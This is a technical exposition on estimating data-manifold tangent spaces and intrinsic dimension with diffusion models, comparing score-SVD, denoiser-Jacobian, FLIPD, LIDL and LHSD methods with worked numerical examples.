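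Suppose the data lie on the first axis of a three-dimensional space, with a standard Gaussian distribution along it, so that d = 3 and k = 1. At σ = 0.1, the true score at x is (−x₁/1.01, −x₂/0.01, −x₃/0.01). For x₀ = (1, 0, 0), adding the noise (0.05, 0.1, −0.1) gives the score (−1.04, −10, 10), and adding (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives (−0.89, −10, −10). These two columns are almost perpendicular to the line and point in different normal directions. With K = 12 copies, the two normal singular values are typically around √12/0.1 ≈ 35, and the tangent one is around 3.4.

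Most of that 3.4 comes from the tangential pull towards the centre of the data, which is nearly the same for every copy. Subtracting the average column from S before the decomposition removes this pull and lowers the tangent singular value to about 0.34. Stanczuk and colleagues don't subtract the average. The shared pull is a single vector, so it can noticeably raise only one tangent singular value. But if the data vary little in many tangent directions, this vector can be long enough to be mistaken for a normal direction, so subtracting the average is a sensible precaution when splitting a gradient.

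Using K = 4d score vectors keeps the normal singular values away from zero. In principle, d − k vectors already span the normal space, but random vectors do not cover all directions equally, so with K = d the smallest normal singular values would be hard to tell from tangent ones. With K = 4d and a small k, random matrix theory puts the normal singular values between about 0.5 and 1.5 times √K/σ. Even with a perfect score, they therefore differ by up to a factor of three, and a tangent direction stands out only if its singular value is well below half the typical normal one.

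For a 32 × 32 colour image, d = 3072 and the algorithm needs 12,288 score evaluations. The Jacobian of the CIFAR-10 decoder in the previous section took 144 decoder passes, not counting the work of finding the latent code. The matrix S has about 38 million entries, which is easy to store, and the decomposition takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations. For a 256 × 256 colour image, the algorithm needs 786,432 evaluations and a matrix of about 600 gigabytes in single precision. The method is practical for a sample of small images, but computationally demanding for a whole dataset or for large images.

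The typical distance of the noisy copies from x₀ is σ√d, which is about 55σ for d = 3072, or 0.55 at σ = 0.01. Stanczuk and colleagues argue informally that more than 99 per cent of the copies lie within 3σ of x₀, so that the manifold's curvature over this distance is negligible, but that percentage applies to a single coordinate. At the larger distance, the copies must still have unique nearest points on the manifold, and the tangent spaces at those points must be almost the same. Where the tangent spaces differ, the decomposition mixes the normal spaces of several points. The theorem also keeps x fixed as σ shrinks, whereas the algorithm samples x closer to the manifold. The conclusion still holds on a flat manifold, because the normal part of each score still grows like 1/σ while the tangent part stays bounded.

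### Projecting a classifier's gradient

Let U_N be the matrix whose columns are the singular vectors classed as normal, and g the gradient of one classifier output at x₀. Then

P_N g = U_N(U_Nᵀg) and P_T g = g − P_N g.

In the line example with g = (3, 4, 4), the normal part is close to (0, 4, 4) and the tangent part to (3, 0, 0). Their squared lengths, 32 and 9, add up to 41, the squared length of g. When k is much smaller than d, storing the k tangent vectors and computing P_T g from them first takes less memory and computation, as with the basis from a decoder.

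*Denoising as Projection* (2026), which analyses how to optimise an objective with a diffusion model while staying on the learned manifold, defines the gradient along the manifold as the ordinary gradient projected onto the tangent space. The projected gradient P_T g is therefore the gradient of the classifier's output when the input can only move along the manifold.

With the score-based method, one can evaluate the classifier's gradient at the real image x₀ and estimate the tangent space by running the score network on noisy copies of x₀. This requires no latent code or reconstruction, and the classifier never has to process a noisy copy.

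Many available diffusion models shrink the clean image x₀ by a factor α before adding noise, so their noisy input is αx₀ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The copies need the same scaling. The scaling changes the length of the score but not its direction, and the noise level relative to the original image becomes σ/α.

### One score vector gives one normal direction

Skipping the 4d evaluations and treating everything perpendicular to a single score vector as tangent works only if the manifold has codimension 1, as the trough in the previous section does. In general there are d − k normal directions, and one vector can identify only one of them.

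In the line example, the score at the first noisy copy was (−1.04, −10, 10). The gradient g = (3, 4, 4) is almost perpendicular to this score, so removing its component along the score lowers the squared length of g only from 41 to 40.95. Almost the whole gradient would then count as tangential, although the true tangential share is 9 out of 41. The error gets worse in higher dimensions. For d = 3072 and k = 144, a random vector has a tangential fraction of about 0.22, but it keeps more than 99.9 per cent of its length after a single direction is removed.

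Some work on guided image generation nevertheless uses "tangential" for every direction perpendicular to the score. *DPAC* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the word to mean tangent to the surfaces of equal density. Those surfaces have d − 1 dimensions, whereas the data manifold has k.

*TCFG* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the decomposition to just two vectors. Text-to-image models usually combine a score computed with the text prompt and one computed without it. Kwon and colleagues stack these two scores, compute the singular value decomposition, and treat the first singular vector as the normal direction. They then discard the rest of the score computed without the prompt, treating it as tangential, and report better image quality for several models. But two vectors span at most two dimensions, and the first singular vector is only the direction that the two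 have most in common, so the discarded part could itself be mostly normal.

They support their reading with 17,000 score vectors per noise level from Stable Diffusion. At every noise level, the singular values drop sharply near the start of the list. If large singular values mark normal directions and the manifold has a low dimension, nearly all directions are normal, so the drop should come near the end. The early drop shows that the scores share a few dominant directions, but it doesn't locate the tangent space. Before comparing a paper's numbers with a tangential fraction, it's important to check which meaning of "tangential" the paper uses.

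### The Hessian and the denoiser's Jacobian

One can also differentiate the score instead of sampling it many times. Let H be the negative Hessian of the log-density, which is minus the derivative of the score with respect to x. For small noise, the score at x₀ + σε is approximately the score at x₀ minus σHε. The columns of S are therefore approximately random Gaussian vectors multiplied by σH, plus a shared vector. A direction in which H has eigenvalue h gets a singular value of about √K σh in S, so both methods rank directions by the same eigenvalues, but differentiating avoids the random scatter from sampling.

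The denoiser D(x) = E[x₀ | x] equals x plus σ² times the score, so its Jacobian is

A = I − σ²H.

A and H have the same eigenvectors. A's eigenvalue is near 0 where H's is near 1/σ², and near 1 where H's is small. Differentiating the weighted average that defines the denoiser shows that A is also the covariance of the clean point given x, divided by σ². Given a noisy image, the possible clean images vary by about σ in each tangent direction, which gives an eigenvalue near 1, and hardly vary in normal directions, which gives an eigenvalue near 0.

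*Landing with the Score* (2025) proves that, for data with a density on a smooth manifold, A converges to the tangent projector P_T as σ goes to 0 at points on the manifold. At nearby points off the manifold, A converges to the derivative of the map that sends x to its nearest point on the manifold, which differs from P_T if the manifold is curved. For example, if x is 0.1 outside a circle of radius 1, moving x a small distance parallel to the tangent moves its nearest point by only 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 of that distance. The eigenvalue of A along the tangent is then about 0.91, even with a perfect score and no noise.

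This method can take much less compute. Computing all of A takes d forward-mode passes through the denoiser, or 3072 for a 32 × 32 colour image, and each pass takes more compute than a plain evaluation. Projecting a single gradient g takes only one forward-mode pass, because the product Ag approximates P_T g directly, without a decomposition and without choosing which directions count as tangent.

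However, A is an exact projector only in the limit of zero noise. At a finite noise level, it multiplies the component of g along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, and the squared lengths of Ag and g − Ag no longer add up to ‖g‖². For example, if g has length 1 and lies along a direction with eigenvalue 0.2, the squared lengths are 0.04 and 0.64, which add up to only 0.68. The quantities gᵀAg and gᵀ(g − Ag) always add up to ‖g‖², and they equal the squared tangent and normal lengths when A is a projector. In this example they are 0.2 and 0.8, so 80 per cent of the squared gradient is still assigned to the normal side.

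*Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions* (2026) proposes training a model to output such a matrix in a single forward pass, using a loss similar to the denoising loss. The matrix converges to the tangent projector. This method avoids differentiating the score, but it requires training another model, whose errors would also affect the split.

### What the noise level decides

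Suppose the data are Gaussian on a flat manifold, with standard deviation s along one tangent direction. Adding noise of standard deviation σ raises the variance in that direction to s² + σ², so H, the negative Hessian of the log-density, has eigenvalue 1/(s² + σ²) there. The data do not vary along a normal direction, so s = 0 and the eigenvalue is 1/σ². The denoiser's Jacobian has eigenvalue s²/(s² + σ²) along the tangent direction and 0 along the normal one.

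| | Tangent, s = 1 | Tangent, s = 0.05 | Normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eigenvalue of H, σ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 80 | 100 |
| Eigenvalue of H, σ = 0.01 | 1.00 | 385 | 10,000 |
| Eigenvalue of A, σ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Eigenvalue of A, σ = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 |

At σ = 0.1, the direction with s = 1 is clearly tangent. The direction with s = 0.05 is also tangent, but its eigenvalue of 80 is so close to the normal value of 100 that random scatter in the sampled scores would make the two impossible to tell apart. At σ = 0.01, its eigenvalue is 385 and the normal value is 10,000, so the two are clearly separated.

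In practice, a direction therefore counts as tangent at noise level σ if the data vary along it by clearly more than σ. For example, if a classifier responds strongly to a faint texture variation that occurs in the data, a split at σ = 0.1 may count that response as off-manifold sensitivity, while a split at σ = 0.01 counts it as on-manifold.

Lowering σ further doesn't always help, because real data are rarely exactly on a surface. If camera noise gives the data a thickness of 0.01 in each normal direction, the same formula applies with s = 0.01. At σ = 0.1 the denoiser's eigenvalue in these directions is 0.01, so they are correctly identified as normal. At σ = 0.001 it is 0.99, and the split would treat camera noise as movement along the manifold. A good noise level is well above the thickness of the data and well below the spread of the variations that should count as tangent. For real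 images such a level may not exist, since there may be variations of every size in between. Stanczuk and colleagues tested data concentrated around a sphere rather than exactly on it, and found that their method stayed reliable as long as the data were close to the sphere. This was an easy case because the sphere's size and thickness were clearly separated.

A trained model also limits how low σ can go, because its score may be inaccurate near the lowest noise level it was trained on. It is therefore best to report the noise level with any tangential fraction and to repeat the split at several levels. If the fraction changes a lot between levels, the classifier is sensitive to variations whose size lies between them.

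### The score Jacobian as a metric

Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, use the Jacobian of the score, J_s, to measure distance rather than to define a fixed set of tangent directions. At a noisy point, they define the squared length of a small step v as ‖J_s v‖² = vᵀJ_sᵀJ_s v. Since J_s = −H, steps are short along tangent directions and long along normal ones. In the Gaussian example at σ = 0.1, a unit step has a squared length of 0.98 for s = 1, 6400 for s = 0.05 and 10,000 for a normal direction.

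A path that is short in this metric runs along the manifold or parallel to it. Saito and Matsubara use this to interpolate between two images. They add noise to both images by running a deterministic sampler in reverse, place a chain of points between them, and adjust the chain to minimise the sum of squared differences between the scores at neighbouring points. This sum approximates the path's energy without computing J_s explicitly. Earlier metrics for diffusion models drew paths towards regions of high density, which tends to give over-smoothed images, whereas the new metric keeps the density roughly constant along a path. Saito and Matsubara also compare it with a metric built from the score vector alone, which penalises movement in only one normal direction.

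Their correction for guided generation is closer to splitting a gradient. Guidance adds a vector Δ to the score at each step, and this vector can push the image off the manifold. They replace it with the solution v of

(I + λJ_sᵀJ_s) v = Δ,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. If Δ lies along a direction in which J_s has singular value j, the equation divides its length by 1 + λj². They approximate the solution with one step of an iterative solver, which needs products with J_s but not the full matrix. In their tests the correction consistently improved a standard measure of image quality and kept the images as close to the text prompt as before.

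Replacing Δ with a classifier's gradient g would give a soft tangential part, but the squared singular values make the correction shrink faint variations more than Ag does. With σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the correction keeps 99 per cent of a component's length along the s = 1 direction, 1 per cent along a normal direction and 1.5 per cent along the s = 0.05 direction, where the denoiser's Jacobian keeps 20 per cent. The metric therefore treats faint variations almost entirely as normal. It requires choosing λ as well as σ.

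Saito and Matsubara point out that a trained score network isn't exactly the gradient of any function, so J_s isn't exactly symmetric and its eigenvectors needn't be perpendicular, or even real. They therefore define the tangent space using the singular vectors of J_s with small singular values, since singular vectors are always real and perpendicular. The same choice is sensible when splitting a classifier's gradient. Their evidence for the metric is better interpolations and better guided images. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't include a measurement of the angle between the estimated and true tangent spaces on images.

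### Perturbing the starting noise

A diffusion model can also supply tangent directions without any derivative. A deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise during generation, so the starting noise z fully determines the final image Φ(z). The sampler then acts like a GAN generator whose latent code has d entries instead of k. Small changes to z produce small changes to the image, which should be mostly tangent to the learned manifold because every output lies close to it.

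*GeoEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this for image editing. It adds a small Gaussian perturbation to z, with a default standard deviation of 0.2, and runs the sampler on the result. After repeating this m times, it applies principal component analysis to the differences between the new images and the original. The k leading components form the tangent basis. The 0.2 applies to the starting noise, so it is not a noise level σ in the earlier sense. If the data are Gaussian, the perturbation moves the output by about 0.2 along a direction with s = 1, about 0.01 along one with s = 0.05, and almost not at all along normal directions.

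Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the span of these differences can tilt away from the true tangent space. Its three terms grow with the outputs' distance from the manifold, with the manifold's curvature times the size of the perturbation, and with the square of that size. All three are divided by a measure of how strongly the perturbations move the output along the manifold. A large perturbation therefore adds error from curvature, while a small one gives differences that are hard to distinguish from the outputs' scatter around the manifold.

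They tested the estimate on a parabola in the plane, where the tangent is known. Their sampled tangent matched the true one better than the leading singular vector of the denoiser's Jacobian did. The test used two dimensions and a small network, and the Jacobian's result depends on the noise level, as the Gaussian example shows. They also argue that the denoiser mostly refines fine texture near the end of sampling, so its Jacobian at very low noise spreads over many small variations. This is a drawback for editing, where the user wants a few meaningful directions, but in a sensitivity split, fine textures that occur in real images belong in the tangent space.

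To edit an image, they take the gradient of CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, project it onto the estimated tangent space, and move the image a short distance along the result. A few steps of adding noise and denoising then bring the image back to the manifold. When they skipped the projection in a test with one prompt, the edit barely changed the image. They explain that the raw gradient pointed mostly along normal directions, and the denoising steps undid the movement along them.

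The bound doesn't guarantee that the basis covers the whole tangent space. Subtracting the mean of ten perturbations leaves at most nine directions. If the manifold has 144 dimensions, at least 135 tangent directions are missing from the basis, and the split counts the sensitivity along them as normal. Zhang and colleagues found that their edits looked stable for 5 to 20 directions, but they only moved the image along the leading one. A tangential fraction would depend much more on the number of directions than those edits did.

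Computing a complete basis takes many sampler runs. With their face-image model, generating one image took about 2.1 seconds, 10 perturbations took 8.4 seconds and 20 took 18.9 seconds. If the time continues to grow at this rate, the 145 perturbations needed for 144 directions would take about two and a half minutes per image. The table compares the compute required for d = 3072 and k = 144, assuming a 50-step sampler.

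| Method | Cost per image |
| --- | --- |
| Singular vectors of 4d scores | 12,288 score evaluations |
| Full Jacobian of the denoiser | 3072 forward-mode passes |
| Product of the denoiser's Jacobian with one gradient | 1 forward-mode pass |
| Perturbed starting noise, complete basis | 145 sampler runs, or 7250 score evaluations |

For a real image, one must first run the sampler in reverse to find the starting noise. Errors in this step give the tangent space at a slightly different image, as an imperfect encoder does for a GAN.

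### Models that work in a compressed space

Stable Diffusion and similar models compress an image with an autoencoder and run the diffusion process on the compressed code. Their score has one entry per coordinate of the code, so any of these methods gives directions in the code's space rather than in pixel space. Saito and Matsubara describe such codes as having tens of thousands of dimensions but an intrinsic dimension of only a few hundred, so the tangent space still has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

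To split the gradient of a classifier that takes pixels, one can map each tangent vector t of the code to pixel space as J_G t, where J_G is the Jacobian of the autoencoder's decoder. This takes one forward-mode pass per tangent vector, and a QR decomposition of the results gives a basis for the tangent space in pixel space. Mapping the normal vectors the same way would be a mistake, because the decoder stretches some directions more than others and so generally does not keep perpendicular vectors perpendicular. The normal space in pixel space is everything perpendicular to the mapped tangent vectors, including all the pixel directions that the decoder cannot produce.

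## Deciding how many directions are tangent

A diffusion model ranks directions by how steeply the density changes along them, and separating tangent from normal directions requires a cutoff in that ranking. The number of directions on the tangent side is the intrinsic dimension k. The projector P_T keeps exactly k directions, and the chance level for the tangential fraction is √(k/d), so one has to fix k before judging whether a tangential fraction is high or low.

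Suppose d = 1024 and the true k is 10. A gradient has 10 per cent of its squared length in the tangent space, spread evenly over its 10 directions, and the rest spread evenly over the 1014 normal directions. The table gives the results for three choices of k.

| k used | Tangential fraction | Chance level | Tangent value per direction ÷ normal value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 10.7 |
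| 10 (correct) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 6.1 |

Counting ten normal directions as tangent barely changes the fraction, but it raises the chance level by 40 per cent and nearly halves the ratio per direction. Missing five tangent directions lowers the fraction by about a third but hardly changes the ratio.

A diffusion model has no latent code to limit k, the number of tangent directions, so k has to be estimated. The estimate has to be made separately for each input because k can differ between regions of the data.

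### The largest drop in the singular values

Stanczuk and colleagues cut the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_d of the matrix of score vectors at their largest drop:

k̂ = d − argmaxᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁).

The argmax is the position after which the singular values drop the most. In the earlier example of a line in three dimensions, they were about 35, 35 and 3.4. The largest drop comes after the second, so the estimated number of tangent directions is k̂ = 3 − 2 = 1. The rule needs only the 4d score evaluations and the decomposition that the projection already uses.

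Stanczuk and colleagues tested the rule on datasets of known dimension, training a diffusion model on each. In a 100-dimensional space, the rule gave estimates of 11 for a 10-dimensional sphere, 51 for a 50-dimensional sphere, and 1 for a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions. For synthetic images of blurred blobs with 10, 20 and 100 degrees of freedom, it gave 12, 21 and 98. For the images with 100 degrees of freedom, a nearest-neighbour estimator, which infers the dimension from the distances between a point and its closest neighbours in the dataset, gave 35 to 40.

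The two methods disagree far more on MNIST, where nobody knows the true dimension. The largest-drop rule gave values from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, and the nearest-neighbour estimator gave 13 or 14 for the whole dataset. With 784 pixels, the chance level is 0.13 for k = 13 and 0.44 for k = 152. To check these values, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at a length of 13 or 14 and levelled off at around 152. This is good evidence that 13 is too low, but weaker evidence for 152, because an autoencoder can need more code entries than the manifold has dimensions. For example, a circle has one dimension, but a continuous code for it needs two numbers.

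For each dataset, they report the largest estimate over many inputs, because they found it came closest to the true value. This makes sense because curvature and uneven density both give the scores a component in tangent directions, which makes those directions look normal and lowers k̂. The maximum is a sensible summary for a dataset, but it may be wrong for the input whose gradient one wants to split.

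### The slope of the log-density

Noise spreads the data into each normal direction, so the density at a point on the manifold falls as the noise grows. A Gaussian of standard deviation σ has a peak height proportional to 1/σ, and the point sits at the peak in all d − k normal directions. The tangent directions have almost no effect, because the data already fill them. For small σ, this gives

log p_σ(x) ≈ (k − d) log σ + constant.

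LIDL measures log p_σ(x) at several noise levels, fits a straight line to it against log σ, and sets k̂ to d plus the line's slope. Tempczyk (2025) describes and tests the method in *Estimating local intrinsic dimension via density estimation*. LIDL originally trained one normalizing flow per noise level. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns data into Gaussian noise, which makes the density computable.

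Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, point out that a single diffusion model already covers every noise level, and that the slope has a closed form. Adding Gaussian noise spreads a density in the way that heat spreads, so that ∂p_σ/∂σ = σ∇²p_σ, where ∇² is the sum of the second derivatives over all d coordinates. Multiplying by σ and dividing by p_σ turns the left side into the slope. On the right, ∇²p_σ/p_σ equals the divergence of the score s plus its squared length, where the divergence is the sum of the derivatives of each score entry with respect to its own coordinate. The result is their estimator, FLIPD:

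k̂ = d + σ²(∇·s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²).

For the line in three dimensions at x = (1, 0, 0) and σ = 0.1, the divergence of the score is −0.99 − 100 − 100 = −200.99 and its squared length is 0.98. The estimate is 3 + 0.01 × (−200.01), which is 1.00 to two decimal places. For models that multiply the clean image by a factor α < 1, one evaluates the score at αx.

FLIPD is closely related to the denoiser's Jacobian A = I − σ²H. The divergence of the score is minus the trace of H, so the trace of A is d + σ²∇·s. When A is a projector, its trace is the number of directions it keeps.

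At a finite noise level, both methods give fractional counts that depend on where the input lies. For example, if the data along a tangent direction are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05, and σ = 0.1, FLIPD counts that direction as 0.2 of a dimension at the centre of the data and as 1.64 dimensions three standard deviations away, where the squared score is larger. *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods* (Tempczyk et al., 2025) analyses this kind of error in general and expresses it as a function of the data's density.

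Computing the divergence exactly takes d derivative computations, as many as the denoiser's full Jacobian. Estimating it from a few random vectors takes fewer but introduces random error. LIDL with a diffusion model multiplies the amount of computation by the number of noise levels.

LIDL's estimates also depend on the noise level. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale photographs of clothing, Tempczyk found that with noise above 0.1, on pixel values scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the estimated dimension of a group of dark garments was about zero. At very low noise the estimates approached d. The ranking of images by estimated dimension was much more stable. When he computed the estimates from two separate sets of noise levels, 80 to 90 per cent of pairs of images kept the same order.

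### Counting the small eigenvalues

The fourth method counts the eigenvalues of the log-density Hessian H that are close to zero, which belong to the tangent directions. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, calls the method LHSD. It passes each eigenvalue λ through a smooth filter and adds up the results:

f(λ) = 1 / (1 + (|λ|/κ)^p), with κ = c/σ²,

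k̂ = f(λ₁) + … + f(λ_d) = tr f(H).

The matrix f(H) has the same eigenvectors as H and eigenvalues f(λ). The value f(λ) is almost 1 when λ is far below the cutoff κ, one half when λ equals κ, and almost 0 when λ is far above κ. The filter uses the absolute value of λ because tangent eigenvalues can be slightly negative. p sets how sharply the filter falls, and c sets where it falls. Osada uses c = 0.1 and p = 4.

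The two tangent directions in the earlier table of eigenvalues have standard deviations 1 and 0.05. At σ = 0.1 the cutoff is 10, so the filter counts the first direction (eigenvalue 0.99) as 0.9999, the fainter one (eigenvalue 80) as 0.0002, and a normal direction (eigenvalue 100) as 0.0001. At σ = 0.01 the cutoff rises to 1000, and the fainter direction, now with eigenvalue 385, counts as 0.98. For Gaussian data on a flat manifold, c = 0.1 puts the cutoff exactly at directions along which the data's standard deviation is 3σ. The choice of c therefore defines "clearly more" in the rule that data vary by clearly more than the noise along a tangent direction.

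Computing all the eigenvalues would take d products of H with a vector. Osada avoids this with a method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature:

1. Draw a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random.
2. Multiply by H repeatedly, m times in all, and build m perpendicular directions from the results. Record how H acts within these directions as a small m × m matrix T.
3. Find the eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_m of T, and the first entry τⱼ of each of its unit eigenvectors.
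4. Compute ‖v‖² Σⱼ τⱼ² f(μⱼ), which approximates vᵀf(H)v.
5. Average over K random vectors. The average of vᵀf(H)v over all such vectors is the trace of f(H).

With m = 5 and K = 8, this takes 40 products with H, regardless of image size. Each product needs only a derivative of the score network, so H never has to be stored. On data with d = 784, LHSD with m = 5 took about 1.2 seconds, and FLIPD took about 120 seconds.

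The filter works only if the cutoff falls in the spectral gap. To check this, Osada defines the transition mass M as the share of all d eigenvalues that lie within 0.2 of the cutoff. He keeps c and p fixed and changes the noise level, which moves both the cutoff and the eigenvalues. M rises when the cutoff reaches the normal eigenvalues and again when it reaches the tangent ones, and the right noise level lies in the valley between the two peaks. M is also near zero when the cutoff is beyond both groups, so a low M alone doesn't show that the cutoff is in the gap. The window of 0.2 is very narrow at low noise, when the cutoff may be 1000. It is safer to also plot all d eigenvalues for a few inputs, which takes d products per input. The faster estimate can then cover the rest of the dataset.

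### Errors from thousands of normal directions

Osada compared the estimators on synthetic data with d = 3072. One dataset had a single piece of dimension 900, and another mixed separate pieces of dimensions 10, 80 and 200. Each came in a flat version and a curved one. He trained one diffusion model per dataset on 500,000 points, used it for every diffusion-based method, and measured the mean absolute error of k̂ on 2000 points.

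| Method | Flat, k = 900 | Curved, k = 900 | Flat, k = 10, 80, 200 | Curved, k = 10, 80, 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours (ESS) | 825.08 | 824.00 | 76.03 | 74.67 |
| Largest drop | 2171.00 | 2171.00 | 2949.10 | 2985.80 |
| LIDL | 2175.78 | 2170.88 | 2006.68 | 454.24 |
| FLIPD | 7.78 | 782.50 | 256.40 | 1240.89 |
| LHSD, m = 5 | 11.53 | 18.79 | 4.70 | 5.19 |

Guessing 80 for every point in the mixed data would give an error of about 63, and every method except LHSD did worse. FLIPD was slightly better than LHSD on the flat 900-dimensional data.

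FLIPD and LIDL fail here because they add up all the eigenvalues. In FLIPD, each normal direction should contribute −1 to the sum, which cancels the 1 it contributes to d. If the trained model's normal eigenvalues are 10 per cent too small, each of the roughly 2975 normal directions adds 0.1 to the estimate, making it about 300 too high. The same error adds only about 0.16 to the filter's total, because at σ = 0.1 an eigenvalue of 90 instead of 100 raises a normal direction's count from 0.0001 to 0.00015.

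With eight Gaussian random vectors, the standard deviation of a FLIPD estimate would be about 27 at this size, because it grows with the number of normal directions. LHSD's standard deviation grows only with k and is about 5 for k = 100. Part of LHSD's remaining error may therefore be random scatter, which more vectors would reduce.

Tempczyk ran LIDL on a 20-dimensional cube in a 30-dimensional space and found a mean error of 0.88. He then padded the same data with coordinates that are always zero, up to 784 dimensions. This adds only normal directions, but the error rose to 13.58.

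The largest-drop rule involves no sum, so its failure needs another explanation. Its error is exactly 2171 on both 900-dimensional datasets, which is what k̂ = 3071 at every point would give. The rule returns 3071 when the largest drop comes right after the first singular value. A single large vector shared by all the noisy copies, such as a systematic error of the score network, would produce that drop. If this is the cause, subtracting the average score vector before the decomposition should help, but Osada's comparison doesn't include this step.

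Osada developed LHSD and also ran this comparison. He gave FLIPD and the largest-drop rule the noise level with the lowest error but set LHSD's from the transition mass, which favoured the two older diffusion methods. His choice of network may have hurt them. For all data with d ≥ 100, he used a U-Net, a convolutional architecture made for images, although these data are not images. Kamkari and colleagues, whose recipe he followed to generate the data, got FLIPD's best results on synthetic data from fully connected networks. The data also favoured LHSD. Osada drew the coordinates of each piece uniformly between −1 and 1, so the flat pieces vary equally in every tangent direction, which leaves a clear gap in the eigenvalues.

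LHSD also depends on the quality of the score. When Osada retrained the models for the mixed data at d = 1024 with 50,000 points instead of 500,000, the error rose from 3.47 to 4.16 on the flat version and from 6.90 to 7.52 on the curved one. This was a mild test, because the training loss on the curved data rose by only 3 per cent. Osada says it is unclear whether a low training loss guarantees accurate eigenvalues on complex real data.

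### The same data in a different form

The true dimension of natural images is unknown, but two trained models should at least agree on it. Kamkari and colleagues found that FLIPD gives different values for natural images with a fully connected network than with a U-Net. With both networks, its ranking of images still followed how well they compress as PNG files, which are larger for more detailed images. FLIPD's correlation with PNG compression was also consistently higher than that of competing estimators. It is therefore a good measure of which images are more complex, but splitting a classifier's gradient requires the actual value of k, which a correct ranking doesn't provide.

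In *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Tempczyk, Filipiak and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of tests for this problem. One maps a known shape into the form of another kind of data without changing its geometry. The other alters real data in ways that change the dimension by a known amount, so it works even when the original dimension is unknown. They conclude that accuracy on simple shapes does not carry over to other kinds of data, and that the leading methods fail under targeted tests.

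Tempczyk's thesis contains detailed results for a version of the benchmark. He shrank Fashion-MNIST images to 16 × 16 pixels and then modified them. Enlarging the images or framing them with mirrored copies adds pixels without raising the intrinsic dimension, except that each copy whose brightness varies at random adds one dimension. The table gives the mean dimension estimates.

| Method | Original | Enlarged to 32 × 32 | Mirrored frame | Frame with 8 random copies |
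| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct change from original | | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Nearest neighbours (ESS) | 15.3 | 12.9 | 14.9 | 16.7 |
| Largest drop | 133.5 | 132.8 | 142.4 | 154.8 |
| LIDL | 138.7 | 197.1 | 227.0 | 257.4 |
| FLIPD | 55.9 | 129.6 | 210.0 | 193.6 |

The largest-drop rule is the most stable of the three neural methods, although its estimates for single images sometimes changed by more than 50 per cent. The original images have 256 pixels, so the chance level for a classifier's gradient would be 0.24 with the nearest-neighbour estimate and 0.74 with the LIDL estimate.

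In another test, Tempczyk raised every pixel value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to the fourth power. The mean largest-drop estimate fell from 133 to 86, and FLIPD's rose above 86,000. Part of the fall is expected, because the fourth power is nearly flat near zero and so shrinks the variation of dark pixels. At a fixed noise level, fewer directions then vary by more than the noise.

The hardest test used synthetic 32 × 32 colour images of one to four arrows. Six numbers describe each arrow's position, rotation and colour, so the true dimensions are 6, 12, 18 and 24. The nearest-neighbour estimates stayed near 15 however many arrows there were. The largest-drop estimates averaged 456, with some near 3000. A surface has no single tangent space at a corner, and Tempczyk suggests that moving and rotating a sharp-edged object traces out a surface with many corners, which the methods don't allow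 for.

Osada's paper comes closest to a reply. He took two shapes from the benchmark, a thin moon of dimension 3 and a narrowing funnel of dimension 2, and mapped them into the 784-pixel space of Fashion-MNIST. Mean errors on the moon and the funnel were 0.69 and 0.66 for LHSD, 0.28 and 1.61 for FLIPD, and 1.01 and 2.31 for the largest-drop rule. He did not include the arrows or the modified real images, so LHSD's accuracy on the benchmark's hardest cases is still unknown.

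The two sets of results also show how much the trained model matters. On versions of the same moon shape, FLIPD's mean error was 3.42 in Tempczyk's thesis and 0.28 in Osada's paper, while the largest-drop rule's was 0.25 in the thesis and 1.01 in the paper, so the two methods ranked in opposite orders. Anyone using these estimators should test them on synthetic data with a known dimension, using the same network and training procedure as for the real data.

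### From a count to a projection

FLIPD and LIDL estimate only the number of tangent directions, k̂. A split also needs the directions themselves. One option is to keep the k̂ directions with the smallest singular values in the matrix of score vectors, but this requires the full decomposition and so loses most of FLIPD's speed advantage. The largest-drop rule gives both the number and the directions.

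LHSD, as Osada uses it, also returns only the number of tangent directions. Its filter gives a matrix f(H) with eigenvalues near 1 along tangent directions and near 0 along normal ones, so f(H) approximates P_T, and f(H)g approximates the tangential part of a classifier's gradient g. Osada uses the filter only for counting, so applying it to gradients is an inference from his method and still needs testing.

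The computation would be nearly the same as for the count. Start the Lanczos steps from g instead of a random vector. Then

gᵀf(H)g / ‖g‖² ≈ Σⱼ τⱼ² f(μⱼ),

which approximates the squared tangential fraction. The tangential part itself is ‖g‖ Q f(T) e₁, where Q is the d × m matrix of the m perpendicular directions and e₁ is the first unit vector of length m. A few steps should be enough when the gap is clear. If H had only the eigenvalues 0 and 1/σ², then g and Hg would already span the tangential and normal parts of g, and two steps would give the exact answer. When the eigenvalues spread over a wide range, as they may for photographs, more steps are necessary.

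The product Ag, where A is the denoiser's Jacobian, takes only one step but is less robust to errors in the score. Suppose 10 per cent of a gradient's squared length is tangential and the model's normal eigenvalues are again 10 per cent too small. Then gᵀAg keeps a tenth of the normal part, so the estimated tangential share is 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, almost double the true value. The filter gives 0.1001.

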